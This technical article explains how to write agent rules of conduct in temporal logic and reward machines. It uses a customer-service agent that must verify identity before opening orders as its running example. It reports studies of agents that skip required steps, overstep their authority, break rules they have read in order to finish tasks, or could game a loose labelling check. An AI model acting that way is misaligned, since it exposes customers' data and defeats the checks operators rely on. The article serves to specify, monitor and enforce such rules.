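# Encoding rules of conduct for AI agents in temporal logic and reward machines

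## Rules about how a task is done, and why a reward for the result misses them

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by choosing one action after another. It may control a robot crossing a building, or it may be a language model that looks up records and sends messages through software tools. Many rules of conduct concern the order of the agent's steps rather than the outcome. For example, an agent may have to ask for confirmation before moving money, or check the distance before booking a flight. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating rules about sequences of events, and computer scientists have used it since the 1970s to specify how programs should behave. A reward machine is a small automaton that gives rewards based on what has happened so far. Researchers use it in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial, error and numerical reward. Both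 can express a rule about a sequence in a form that a program can check.

In *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, an online shop's agent must identify the customer before it opens an order, but its reward depends only on whether it resolves the customer's request. A language model plays the customer. The shop's written policy requires the agent to begin by finding the customer's user id, by email or by name and zip code, even if the customer has already supplied the id. When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the one correct final database and checks that the agent's messages contain the required facts. The reward is 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise.

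Agents do break this rule. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a customer called Sofia Li wants to return a digital camera and gives an order number. The agent under test, whose conduct a second language model was supposed to be checking, opened the order and told her what was in it without first verifying who she was.

Suppose the customer's first message contains her email address, the order number and the request. Two runs might then go like this:

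| Step | Compliant run | Shortcut run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the customer by email | Opens the order |
| 2 | Opens the order | Lists the details of the return; the customer agrees |
| 3 | Lists the details of the return; the customer agrees | Files the return |
| 4 | Files the return | |
| Reward | 1 | 1 |

Looking up a customer and opening an order only read from the database, so both runs leave it in the same final state. The shortcut is harmless if the simulated customer owns the order, but it reveals someone else's purchases if the customer is a stranger who has the order number. Yao and colleagues wrote that a reward of 1 is perhaps "necessary but not sufficient" for a good episode, since the agent might file a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

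The same pattern occurs outside shops. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) shows two runs of an agent that answers questions about a codebase. In one, the agent searches, reads the file and answers. In the other, it gives the same answer from memory without opening any files, so a test of the answer alone cannot distinguish the two runs.

### The example as a decision process

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) writes an MDP as a tuple ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩, and each part corresponds to something in the shop.

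S is the set of states, where a state consists of the contents of the database and the conversation with the customer so far. A is the set of actions, such as "look up customer", "open order" and "send message". The function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The database responds predictably, but the customer is less predictable. The reward function r assigns a number to each transition. In the shop, this number is 0 except at the end of a successful run. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much less a reward counts for each step of delay.

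A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Following a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run; each column of the table summarises one. The discounted return of a trajectory is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and training looks for a policy whose expected return is as high as possible. With γ = 1 both runs in the table return exactly 1. With γ = 0.99 the compliant run returns 0.99³, about 0.970, and the shortcut returns 0.99², about 0.980. The shortcut now scores higher, simply because it is a step shorter.

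To state the rule one needs a coarser description than the full trajectory. An atomic proposition is a basic yes-or-no fact about a step. Three are enough here: *identified* (the agent has just looked up the customer successfully), *opened* (it has just opened an order) and *resolved* (it has just completed the request). The labelling function is the program that decides which of them are true at each step. Formally it is a function L: S × A × S → 2^P, which takes a transition and returns a subset of the set P of propositions. Applied along a trajectory it produces a trace, the sequence of label sets:

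- compliant run: {identified}, {opened}, { }, {resolved}
- shortcut run: {opened}, { }, {resolved}

Under the rule, *opened* may not occur until *identified* has occurred. This can be written as one short formula in temporal logic or as an automaton with a handful of states. The word "trace" is used in different ways. Kamath and colleagues, for instance, use it for the fuller list of tool inputs, outputs and stored data, from which one could compute the labels.

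### What a reward for the result does to the rule

Scoring an agent by the final state of the database is standard practice. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that τ-bench can also check individual actions and messages, but that the main reward omits those checks in most tasks. The benchmark is also used to train agents, as in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026).

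A common method of training on outcomes samples several runs of the same task, such as the two in the table, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Li and Shi (2026) point out in *RLVP* that if every run succeeds, every score equals the average and the update is zero. The agent therefore learns nothing about identification from a group of successes, even if half of them comply and half take the shortcut. When Li and Shi trained small models on simulated administration and customer-service tasks with a reward for the outcome alone, the models learned the tasks but broke the procedural rules in nearly every episode. On TerminalBench, where an agent types commands into a real computer system, agents trained this way took 3.71 harmful actions per episode. Adding a penalty for each harmful action reduced that to 0.66. Both versions solved only about a tenth of the tasks, so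 the experiment is weak evidence of how the penalty would work on a capable agent.

Training can also remove steps like the identity lookup by accident. In the multi-turn training work just mentioned, the agent received a small reward of 0.3 for each read-only tool call. The score for the whole run outweighed this reward, and training still suppressed read-only steps that the task needed.

Several groups have tried to measure how often agents get a good result by a bad procedure. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined τ-bench runs by three models released in 2025 and found violations in 27% to 78% of the runs the benchmark had counted as successes. When runs with violations no longer counted as successes, GPT-5's success rate on the retail tasks fell from 0.79 to 0.58, and Mistral-Large-3's fell from 0.68 to 0.16. The violations include misquoted policies, wrong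 prices and unanswered questions as well as broken rules about the order of steps. A language model judged the runs, but the researchers also read all 131 suspect airline cases and agreed with it in about 94% of them.

Some violations are trivial, too. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) examine an airline conversation that earned a perfect reward. The agent's violations included telling the customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense", although the airline's policy bans subjective comments. The agent also did not re-read the bookings after cancelling two of them. Sharma and colleagues' tool had predicted that a proper run would include this check, which matters more if a cancellation can fail silently.

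*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models and found that the more capable ones tended to overstep their authority more often. Each of its 648 tasks had a permitted route and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task in 92% of runs and overstepped its authority in 57%. Llama-4-Maverick overstepped in only 3%, but it completed just 27%, and an agent that does little has few chances to overstep. The shortcuts were seldom necessary, since for 86% of the tasks analysed at least one run succeeded without any violation. Because the tasks were designed to tempt, the results don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary use, but they do show that being good at a task does not make an agent keep to the limits set on it.

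Agents seldom break such rules out of ignorance. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule written in an internal document. The models broke the rule in 32.2% of runs. When the surrounding software added an instruction to keep going until the job was done, the figure rose to 43.6%. In 98.3% of those violations, the text of the rule had appeared in a tool's output before the agent first used the tools needed to carry out the task.

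### Why the rule needs memory

The obvious fix is to include the rule in the reward. How hard that is depends on what the reward function takes as input.

Just before the agent opens the order, it has already looked up the customer in the compliant run but not in the shortcut run. A lookup changes neither the database nor the conversation, so the state s is the same in both runs, as are the action a and the next state s′. A reward of the form R(s, a, s′) must therefore assign the same value to opening the order in both runs, and a penalty for opening it would apply equally to the compliant agent.

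What about paying a bonus b for the lookup itself? Let V be the return from the opening of the order onward, with any fine included. An agent that makes n lookups before it opens the order then gets

G(n) = b(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) + γⁿV,

and one further lookup changes its return by

G(n+1) − G(n) = γⁿ(b − (1 − γ)V).

The sign of the right-hand side does not depend on n. With γ = 0.99 and no fine, V is about 0.98 and the threshold (1 − γ)V is about 0.0098. If the bonus b is smaller than that, the agent does best by never looking up the customer. If b is larger, every additional lookup is worthwhile, so the agent does best by looking up the same customer forever. No value of b makes the agent look up the customer once and then process the return.

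*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) defines a reward as Markovian if it depends only on the most recent transition. A non-Markovian reward also depends on earlier history. It is a function of the whole sequence of states and actions, (S × A)* → ℝ, where the star means "sequences of any finite length". "Subtract 1 if the agent opens an order without an earlier successful lookup" is a non-Markovian reward over the shop's states. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) credits Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove with extending MDPs with non-Markovian rewards in 1996. *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds* (2021) describes a convenient way to write such a reward, as a list of pairs, each containing a temporal formula and a reward value. A history receives the values for all the formulas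 it satisfies.

The policy, like the reward, needs memory. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) therefore defines a policy as a mapping from histories to actions, rather than from single states. An agent that could observe only the database and the conversation could not tell whether it had already done the lookup.

Treating the entire transcript as the state makes every reward Markovian by definition, and a language-model agent normally has its earlier tool calls in its input already. But the number of states then grows without limit, no state ever recurs within a run, and somebody still has to write the function that reads a transcript and decides whether the agent broke the rule. The identification rule only requires remembering whether a successful lookup has happened yet. Adding that fact to the state splits "open order" into two transitions, one before identification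 and one after, and a Markovian reward can assign them different values. Reward machines generalise this step. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that rewards may be non-Markovian relative to the environment's states and still be Markovian once the state includes the machine's state as well.

### Three uses for a checkable rule, and the labels they share

Once a program can tell from the trace whether the agent has broken the rule, a developer can include the result in the reward. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) uses the reward u − λv, where u is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, v is the number of forbidden calls, and λ is the penalty for each. Training can instead treat violations as a separate cost and keep their expected number below a limit, so that task success cannot make up for exceeding it. The program can also check each tool call before it runs and block any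 that would break the rule. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) does this for a travel-booking agent. Its system rejects a flight booking at the second step, tells the agent to check the distance first, and accepts a booking at the fifth.

These uses are easy to combine. Yu trains an agent on the verdicts of the same checker that blocks its calls. According to his analysis, the agent learns most from the verdicts when it can succeed at the task without following the rule, and when the guarded action is sometimes allowed and sometimes not. "Open order" meets both conditions.

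All of these rules depend on the labelling function, which sets conditions such as *identified* to true or false. If it sets *identified* to true whenever the agent calls the shop's lookup tool, even when the tool returns "user not found", an agent can satisfy the rule by entering a made-up address. Kamath and colleagues therefore require in their version that the lookup succeeded and that the user it found owns the order. A fixed program can check these conditions because the tool's answers have a fixed format. Where tools reply in ordinary prose, Anand and colleagues use another language model to assign the labels, and a wrong label can let a forbidden call through or block a permitted one.

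## Linear temporal logic and the automata that check it

The identification rule takes one line in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977. LTL extends ordinary propositional logic with operators that refer to later steps of a trace. Its grammar is

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

where p is an atomic proposition, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", X means "next" and U means "until". The symbols ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then") are the usual abbreviations.

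Every formula is either true or false at each step of a trace. Let t = t₁t₂t₃… be a trace, where each tᵢ is a label set, and let t, i ⊨ φ mean that φ holds at step i. The definition goes case by case:

- t, i ⊨ p if p is in tᵢ
- t, i ⊨ ¬φ if φ does not hold at step i
- t, i ⊨ φ ∧ ψ if both φ and ψ hold at step i
- t, i ⊨ X φ if φ holds at step i + 1
- t, i ⊨ φ U ψ if ψ holds at some step k ≥ i, and φ holds at every step from i up to k − 1

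A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 1. The remaining operators are shorthand. F φ ("eventually") is true U φ, and G φ ("always") is ¬F¬φ. φ R ψ ("release") is ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ), and φ W ψ ("weak until") is (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

LTL traces are infinite. To try the operators on the compliant run, suppose that nothing more happens after its fourth step, which gives the trace {identified}, {opened}, { }, {resolved}, { }, { }, …

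| Operator | Meaning | Example | Value on this trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| X φ | φ holds at the next step | X opened | True: step 2 has *opened* |
| F φ | φ holds now or later | F resolved | True: step 4 has *resolved* |
| G φ | φ holds now and at every later step | G ¬opened | False: step 2 has *opened* |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds until then | identified U opened | True: *identified* holds at step 1, *opened* at step 2 |
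| φ R ψ | ψ holds up to and including the first step with φ, or forever if there is none | opened R identified | False: *identified* would have to hold at step 2 as well |
| φ W ψ | Like U, but ψ may never hold if φ holds forever | ¬opened W identified | True: *identified* holds at once |

U and W differ only when ψ never holds. Suppose a customer asks about opening hours, and the agent neither looks anyone up nor opens an order. The trace is an infinite sequence of empty sets. On this trace, ¬opened U identified is false because U requires *identified* to hold at some point, while ¬opened W identified is true.

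### Traces that end

Conversations with customers end, so their rules can be written in LTLf, the version of LTL for finite traces. LTLf keeps the grammar of LTL, but G covers only the steps through the last one, and F φ requires φ to hold at some step by the last one. X needs the most care. The last step has no successor, so X φ is false there whatever φ is. LTLf therefore adds a weak next, N φ = ¬X¬φ, which is always true at the last step. In the four-step compliant trace, X resolved and X ¬resolved are both false at step 4, which could not happen on an infinite trace.

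Some formulas mean something different on finite traces. G F *answered* requires *answered* to hold infinitely often on an infinite trace, but on a finite trace it requires only that *answered* hold at the last step. This is because G requires F *answered* to hold at every step, including the last, which has no later steps.

LTLf is the right logic for a completed run, but not for one in progress. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) point out that someone monitoring a system sees only the beginning of a longer behaviour. Three steps into the compliant run, F resolved is false under LTLf, although the agent resolves the request one step later. A monitor needs a verdict that accounts for every way the run might continue.

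### The identification rule as a formula and an automaton

The rule that the agent opens no order until it has identified the customer is

¬opened W identified.

Business-process modellers use the same pattern. DECLARE, a language for rules about business processes, has a template called "precedence", which De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti (2022), in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*, translate as (¬b U a) ∨ G¬b. This formula is the weak-until operator written out in full. The strong U would be wrong here because it would count the conversation about opening hours as a violation. The release formula identified R ¬opened differs from weak until only in that it also forbids opening an order in the same step as the lookup. An agent that makes one tool call per step can't do that anyway, but if an agent can send several calls at once, whoever writes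 the rule has to decide whether to allow it.

To turn the formula into an automaton, split it into a condition on the current step and a condition on the rest of the trace:

φ W ψ ≡ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ W ψ)).

Put *identified* for ψ and ¬opened for φ, and consider what the first label set might contain. If it contains *identified*, the formula is true whatever follows. If it contains *opened* but not *identified*, the formula is false whatever follows. If it contains neither, the rest of the trace has to satisfy the original formula, so nothing has changed. That gives three states:

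| Current state | Label set has *identified* | Has *opened* but not *identified* | Has neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (start) | Satisfied | Violated | Waiting |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

This is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). Formally a DFA consists of a finite set of states, an input alphabet (here the label sets, 2^P), a start state, a transition function that maps a state and a label set to the next state, and a set of accepting states. It accepts a trace if it is in an accepting state when the trace ends. "Waiting" and "satisfied" are accepting here, and "violated" is not. On the two runs from the shop, the automaton behaves as follows:

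| Step | Compliant trace | State afterwards | Shortcut trace | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {identified} | Satisfied | {opened} | Violated |
| 2 | {opened} | Satisfied | { } | Violated |
| 3 | { } | Satisfied | {resolved} | Violated |
| 4 | {resolved} | Satisfied | | |

So the automaton distinguishes the two runs at the first step, even though they earned the same reward. A late lookup would not make the shortcut run compliant, because no transition leaves the "violated" state.

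No transition leaves "satisfied" either, so after one successful lookup the rule lets the agent open any order, including another customer's. Preventing this requires a new proposition, say *foreign*, and another rule, G ¬foreign. The labelling function sets *foreign* to true when the agent opens an order that does not belong to the identified customer.

### What a finite trace can settle

Partway through a run, a monitor returns "true" if every infinite continuation satisfies the formula, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "unknown" otherwise. A formula is a safety property if the monitor returns "false" after finitely many steps on every trace that violates it. It is a guarantee property if the monitor returns "true" after finitely many steps on every trace that satisfies it. Formulas in both classes are finitary, which means that for each one, some fixed number of steps is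 always enough to decide whether a trace satisfies it. Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) that finitary formulas are the only LTL formulas an agent can learn to satisfy with a general guarantee.

Here are five rules that a shop or an airline might give its agent:

| Rule | Formula | Class | Finite refutation | Finite confirmation |
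|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer within the first two steps | identified ∨ X identified | Finitary | Always | Always |
| Open no order before identifying the customer | ¬opened W identified | Safety | Always | Only once a lookup succeeds |
| At some point, tell the customer that you are an AI | F disclosed | Guarantee | Never | Always |
| If you ever cancel a booking, tell the customer at some point | F cancelled → F told | Obligation | Never | Only once the agent has told the customer |
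| Answer every complaint eventually | G(complaint → F answered) | None of these | Never | Never |

Here "obligation" is a technical term, unrelated to duties, for any combination of safety and guarantee properties using "and", "or" and "not". The rule about cancellations is an obligation because it amounts to G ¬cancelled ∨ F told, which joins a safety property and a guarantee property with "or".

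No finite beginning of a run can settle the complaints rule, because the agent breaks the rule if only complaints follow and keeps it if only answers follow. The verdict therefore stays "unknown" forever, and Amjad and colleagues conclude that no run-time monitor will ever be useful for a rule of this form. Their argument assumes behaviour that never ends, but a shop's conversations do end. When one closes, LTLf gives a definite verdict, counting an unanswered complaint as a violation, but this verdict comes too late to prevent anything. One compromise is a logic called RV-LTL, which replaces "unknown" with the provisional verdict that LTLf would give if the trace stopped now.

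A rule is often better with a deadline. "Answer every complaint within ten steps" is a safety property, since any violation is detectable ten steps after the complaint. The rule about disclosing that the agent is an AI also becomes finitary with a deadline. However, deadlines forbid some harmless behaviour, such as answering at the eleventh step.

Every rule is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property, which is one that no finite trace can refute. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved this in the 1980s, and Amjad and colleagues prove it again by a different route. For example, the strong until φ U ψ is equivalent to (φ W ψ) ∧ F ψ. A shop that wrote ¬opened U identified would be telling its agent to open no order before a lookup and to look somebody up eventually. A monitor can catch a breach of the first requirement as it happens, but not of the second.

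### From formula to automaton

The method that produced the three-state automaton works in general. It splits each operator into a part about the current step and a part about the rest, replaces the propositions with their current truth values, and simplifies. The resulting formula describes the rest of the trace and serves as the next state. Simplification is needed to keep the number of states finite. If φ is the complaints rule, the label set {complaint} leads to φ ∧ F answered. A second complaint leads to φ ∧ F answered ∧ F answered, and unless the program treats this as the same formula, it will create new states forever. Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis*, avoid this by merging formulas that are equivalent in propositional logic.

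Weak simplification can also delay a verdict. Amjad and colleagues give the example X a ∨ X ¬a, which is true on every infinite trace, but a program that only simplifies locally doesn't return true until it has read a step.

Once duplicates are merged, the complaints rule needs two states, "nothing pending" (φ) and "pending" (φ ∧ F answered). A complaint without an immediate answer moves the automaton from the first to the second, and an answer moves it back. The automaton accepts a finite trace if it ends in "nothing pending", the accepting state. An infinite trace has no end, so a Büchi automaton accepts it if the run visits an accepting state infinitely often. The same two states work for this condition, because the run visits "nothing pending" infinitely often exactly when every complaint gets an answer.

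Safety and guarantee properties do not need this. Duret-Lutz and colleagues note that a deterministic automaton for a safety property rejects only by reaching a rejecting state that it can never leave, like "violated" above, and that one for a guarantee property accepts only by reaching an accepting state that it can never leave. In an automaton for an obligation, every loop consists only of accepting states or only of rejecting states, which makes the automaton almost as easy to handle and minimise as a DFA. They count 40 obligations among the 55 specification patterns that Dwyer and colleagues collected, but only about 27% of the 959 specifications from a competition for program-synthesis tools are obligations. Neither collection consists of rules of conduct, so the share of obligations among such rules is unknown.

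Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express some formulas. The standard example is F G p, "from some point on, always p". *A Direct Translation from LTL with Past to Deterministic Rabin Automata* (2024) describes the classic method, which translates the formula into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, one that may have several possible next states, and then makes it deterministic. The result needs a richer acceptance condition, such as one that also lists states the run may visit only finitely often. This matters for agents meant to run indefinitely, such as a patrolling robot, but an agent that handles one conversation at a time never needs it.

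According to *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024), a nondeterministic automaton for an LTLf formula may be exponentially larger than the formula, and a DFA doubly exponentially larger. Roughly, each state of the nondeterministic automaton is a set of subformulas that the rest of the trace must satisfy, and n subformulas have 2ⁿ such sets. The DFA has to track every state the nondeterministic automaton could be in, so it can have up to 2^(2ⁿ) states. For n = 5, the nondeterministic automaton has up to 32 states and the DFA up to about 4.3 billion.

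These are worst cases, and Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues report in *LTL and Beyond* that translation tools work well in practice. Still, a simple-looking formula can require a large automaton. For example, "at some step the agent asked for confirmation, and the run ended exactly ten steps later" is written F(asked ∧ X¹⁰ last), where X¹⁰ is ten X's in a row and *last* = ¬X true holds only at the final step. A DFA has no advance information about when the run will end, so it has to record whether the agent asked at each of the last eleven steps, which takes 2¹¹ = 2,048 states.

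### Rules about the past

Pure-past LTL replaces X and U by Y ("yesterday", meaning at the previous step) and S ("since"). The formula φ S ψ holds if ψ held at some step up to now and φ has held at every step after it. O φ ("once") means that φ has held at least once so far, and H φ ("historically") that it has held at every step so far. A trace satisfies a pure-past formula if the formula holds at the last step. The identification rule becomes

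H(opened → O identified):

whenever the agent has opened an order, a lookup had already succeeded by then.

A monitor for this formula needs two bits of memory. One records whether a lookup has succeeded, and switches on at the first *identified*. The other records whether the agent has complied, and switches off if the agent opens an order while the lookup bit is still off, which happens at step 1 of the shortcut trace. In general, one bit for each temporal operator is enough, because the current value of φ S ψ depends only on the current values of φ and ψ and on its own value one step earlier. With n operators there are at most 2ⁿ combinations of bits, so the DFA is singly rather than doubly exponential. A monitor can also run without constructing the DFA, so for the eleven-step example it can store about eleven bits instead of a table of 2,048 states.

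De Giacomo and colleagues explain the difference intuitively. Evaluating a formula about the future requires considering all possible continuations, whereas evaluating one about the past requires only the history. They use this in planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that satisfies a formula. Their planner tracks the truth of a few subformulas instead of building the automaton.

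Many rules of conduct ask whether the agent has already done something, and for those the past tense is natural. One of De Giacomo and colleagues' examples, about paying a fare before boarding a bus, carries over to returns that need the customer's confirmation:

H(filed → Y(¬filed S confirmed)).

Each time the agent files a return, the customer must have confirmed since the previous filing. The simpler formula H(filed → O confirmed) would let a single confirmation cover every later return.

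Pure-past LTL and LTLf can express exactly the same properties of finite traces, but the best known algorithms for translating between them are triply exponential in the worst case. Pure-past LTL therefore offers a saving only if someone writes the rule in it from the start.

### Quantities, counting and the limits of LTL

Signal temporal logic extends temporal logic to measurements that vary over time. Its atomic statements compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and its operators carry time limits. For example, G[0,10](distance ≥ 0.5) means that the robot stays at least half a metre from people for the next ten seconds. Besides being true or false, a formula has a degree of satisfaction, usually called its robustness. For distance ≥ 0.5, this is the distance minus 0.5. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, G takes the minimum over the interval and F takes the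 maximum. If the measured distances are 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 metres, the robustness of the example is 0.1. If the last distance is 0.4 instead, the robustness is −0.1. A positive value means that the robot complied, a negative value means that it did not, and the size shows by how much. This is useful in training, where a near miss should not count the same as a collision. Robustness needs care when a rule mixes quantities, because the minimum of a distance in metres and a delay in seconds depends on the choice of units.

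LTL also cannot express some rules that involve counting. Suppose an agent must save its work at every odd-numbered step and may save at other steps too. The formula saved ∧ G(saved → X X saved) forces a save at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, but it is too strict. If the agent also saves at step 2, the formula forces a save at every later even step. No LTL formula captures the rule exactly, because LTL cannot in general distinguish odd steps from even ones. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) shows that even TPTL, which extends LTL with clocks, cannot express a timed property of this kind.

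An automaton handles the rule easily, with one state for odd steps, one for even steps and one for "violated". So finite automata can check more rules than LTLf can express. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, proposed linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf) to close the gap. LDLf puts regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text, inside the temporal operators. The formula [ρ]φ means that φ holds after every stretch of the trace, starting from the current step, that matches the pattern ρ. The saving rule is

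[(true; true)*](⟨saved⟩tt ∨ end).

Here "true" matches any step, the semicolon means "followed by" and the star means "any number of times", so the pattern matches every stretch of even length. After each of these, either the trace is over (*end*) or the next step has *saved* (⟨saved⟩tt). LDLf can express every rule that a DFA can check, and De Giacomo and Vardi found that this extra power requires essentially no extra computation. However, LDLf formulas like this one are harder to read.

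Finite automata also cannot check some rules. Checking "Never issue more refunds than a supervisor has approved" requires counting unused approvals, and no finite set of states can hold that count if it has no upper limit. If unused approvals are capped at 20, for example, an automaton can check the rule with 22 states, one for each count from 0 to 20 and one for "violated". No formula about a single trace can express a rule that the agent must treat two customers alike, because compliance depends on how two traces compare.

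## Reward machines

The automaton for the identification rule can only accept or reject a trace. A reward machine is an automaton that also outputs a reward at every step, so a developer can train an agent with it. Toro Icarte and colleagues define one as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the start state.
- F is a set of terminal states. The episode ends when the machine reaches one of them. For a task that never ends, F is empty.
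- δᵤ: U × 2^P → U ∪ F is the transition function, which maps a machine state and a label set to the next machine state.
- δᵣ: U × 2^P → ℝ is the reward function, which maps the same two inputs to a number.

Strictly speaking, this is a "simple" reward machine. In the general version, δᵣ assigns each machine state a reward function over transitions (s, a, s′), so the reward can depend on details that the labels leave out, such as how much force a robot applies to its joints.

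The customer-service agent needs two ordinary states and a terminal one. Each cell of the table gives the next state and the reward, assuming that the agent makes one tool call per step and so earns at most one label:

| Current state | *identified* | *opened* | *resolved* | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (start) | Known, 0 | Waiting, −1 | Done, 1 | Waiting, 0 |
| Known | Known, 0 | Known, 0 | Done, 1 | Known, 0 |

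This machine has no "violated" state because it penalizes the agent as soon as a breach occurs. It penalizes every premature opening until the agent looks up the customer. If a customer only asks about opening hours, the machine moves directly from Waiting to Done, and the agent earns the reward of 1 without a lookup.

On the compliant run the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 1, and with γ = 0.99 the return is about 0.970, as before. On the shortcut run they are −1, 0, 1, and the return falls from 0.980 to about −0.020. A fine of 0.01 would be enough to make the compliant run score higher, but only because complying adds just one step. If half of all customers gave up when the agent asked for their email address, complying would return about 0.485 on average, and the fine would have to exceed 0.495. The fine needed therefore depends on how much task reward the agent loses by following the rule, which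 the designer may not know in advance.

A reward machine also solves the problem with the lookup bonus. A Markovian bonus made the agent look up the customer either never or forever, but a reward machine can give the bonus only on the transition from Waiting to Known. If the bonus is slightly larger than 0.0098, one lookup is worthwhile, and a second earns nothing and delays the final reward.

### The product MDP

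To train the agent, a program runs the environment and the machine side by side. The state of the resulting product MDP is a pair ⟨s, u⟩ of an environment state and a machine state. Its transition probabilities are

p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The environment's transitions are unchanged. At each step, the labelling function L assigns labels to the transition (s, a, s′), and these labels, together with the machine's current state u, determine the machine's next state. The reward for the step is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)).

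In the shop, the compliant agent moves from ⟨s, Waiting⟩ to ⟨s, Known⟩ before opening the order. Opening the order earns 0 from ⟨s, Known⟩ and −1 from ⟨s, Waiting⟩. Each reward now depends only on the latest transition, so it is Markovian in the product.

The drawback is a larger state space, here about twice as large. The policy also takes the form π(a | s, u), so the surrounding software has to give the agent the machine's state, u. That state records only what the reward depends on. Anything else the agent needs to remember, such as which order it has open, has to be in s or in the agent's own memory.

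### Learning from a machine the agent can read

Any standard algorithm can learn in the product MDP. One is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the return from taking action a in ⟨s, u⟩ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate part of the way towards

r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Plain Q-learning treats the reward as a number from an unknown source. But somebody wrote the reward machine, and Toro Icarte and colleagues developed three methods that let the learning program use what is in it.

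The first is counterfactual experience. After each real step, the program goes through every machine state ū and computes the reward and next machine state that the same step would have produced from there. When the shop's agent opens an order too early, the program records a reward of −1 for Waiting and also a reward of 0 for Known, even though the agent has not yet looked anyone up. The extra records are accurate because the environment's response, p(s′ | s, a), does not depend on the machine state. Tabular Q-learning with these records still converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Counterfactual experience works only with off-policy algorithms, which can learn from steps that the current policy did not take.

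Counterfactual experience adds little if s is the full transcript, as it usually is for a language-model agent. The reward machine is always in Known when the transcript contains a successful lookup, so the imagined combination of that transcript with Waiting never occurs.

The second method splits the task into options, small policies that are each trained to move the reward machine from one state to another. A higher-level policy chooses among them. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of an agent that must carry coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. One option fetches the coffee and another delivers it. The agent learns all the options at once, which is fast, but each option is short-sighted. The coffee option takes the agent to the nearest coffee machine, even when using a more distant one would make the whole trip to the office shorter.

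The third is automated reward shaping, which Camacho and colleagues had applied to reward machines in 2019. Shaping adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward, where the potential Φ is any function of the state. If all terminal states have potential 0, the discounted additions along a completed run sum to −Φ(start), whatever the agent does. All returns from the same start shift by the same amount, so the optimal policies don't change. To choose Φ, the program treats the machine as a small MDP in which the agent can produce any labels, computes the value v(u) of each machine state, and sets Φ = −v.

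For the coffee task with γ = 0.9, the value is 0.9 before the agent has the coffee and 1 afterwards. An uneventful step then earns an extra 0.09 without coffee and 0.1 with it, which gives the agent a reason to fetch the coffee. Stepping on a decoration earns an immediate 0.9 or 1.0 because it leads to a terminal state. It is still not a good choice, since standing still forever is worth just as much (0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9) and delivering the coffee is worth more. The designer cannot remove this odd reward by giving bad endings a lower potential, because the guarantee requires all terminal states to have the same potential.

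In the shop, automated shaping would not help with the rule. The method assumes that the agent can produce *resolved* at any time, so Waiting and Known both have the value 1, and the shaped rewards do not encourage a lookup.

### How well the methods work

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the methods in four simulated environments. The first, the office, was a small grid with four tasks that all forbade breaking decorations. Over 60 runs, Q-learning with counterfactual experience soon performed all four tasks optimally, far ahead of plain Q-learning on the product MDP. The options method learned faster at first but settled on worse policies. The second environment was a larger grid modelled on the game Minecraft, with ten construction tasks, ten random maps and six runs per map. Rewards there were so rare that plain Q-learning made almost no progress and fell much further behind.

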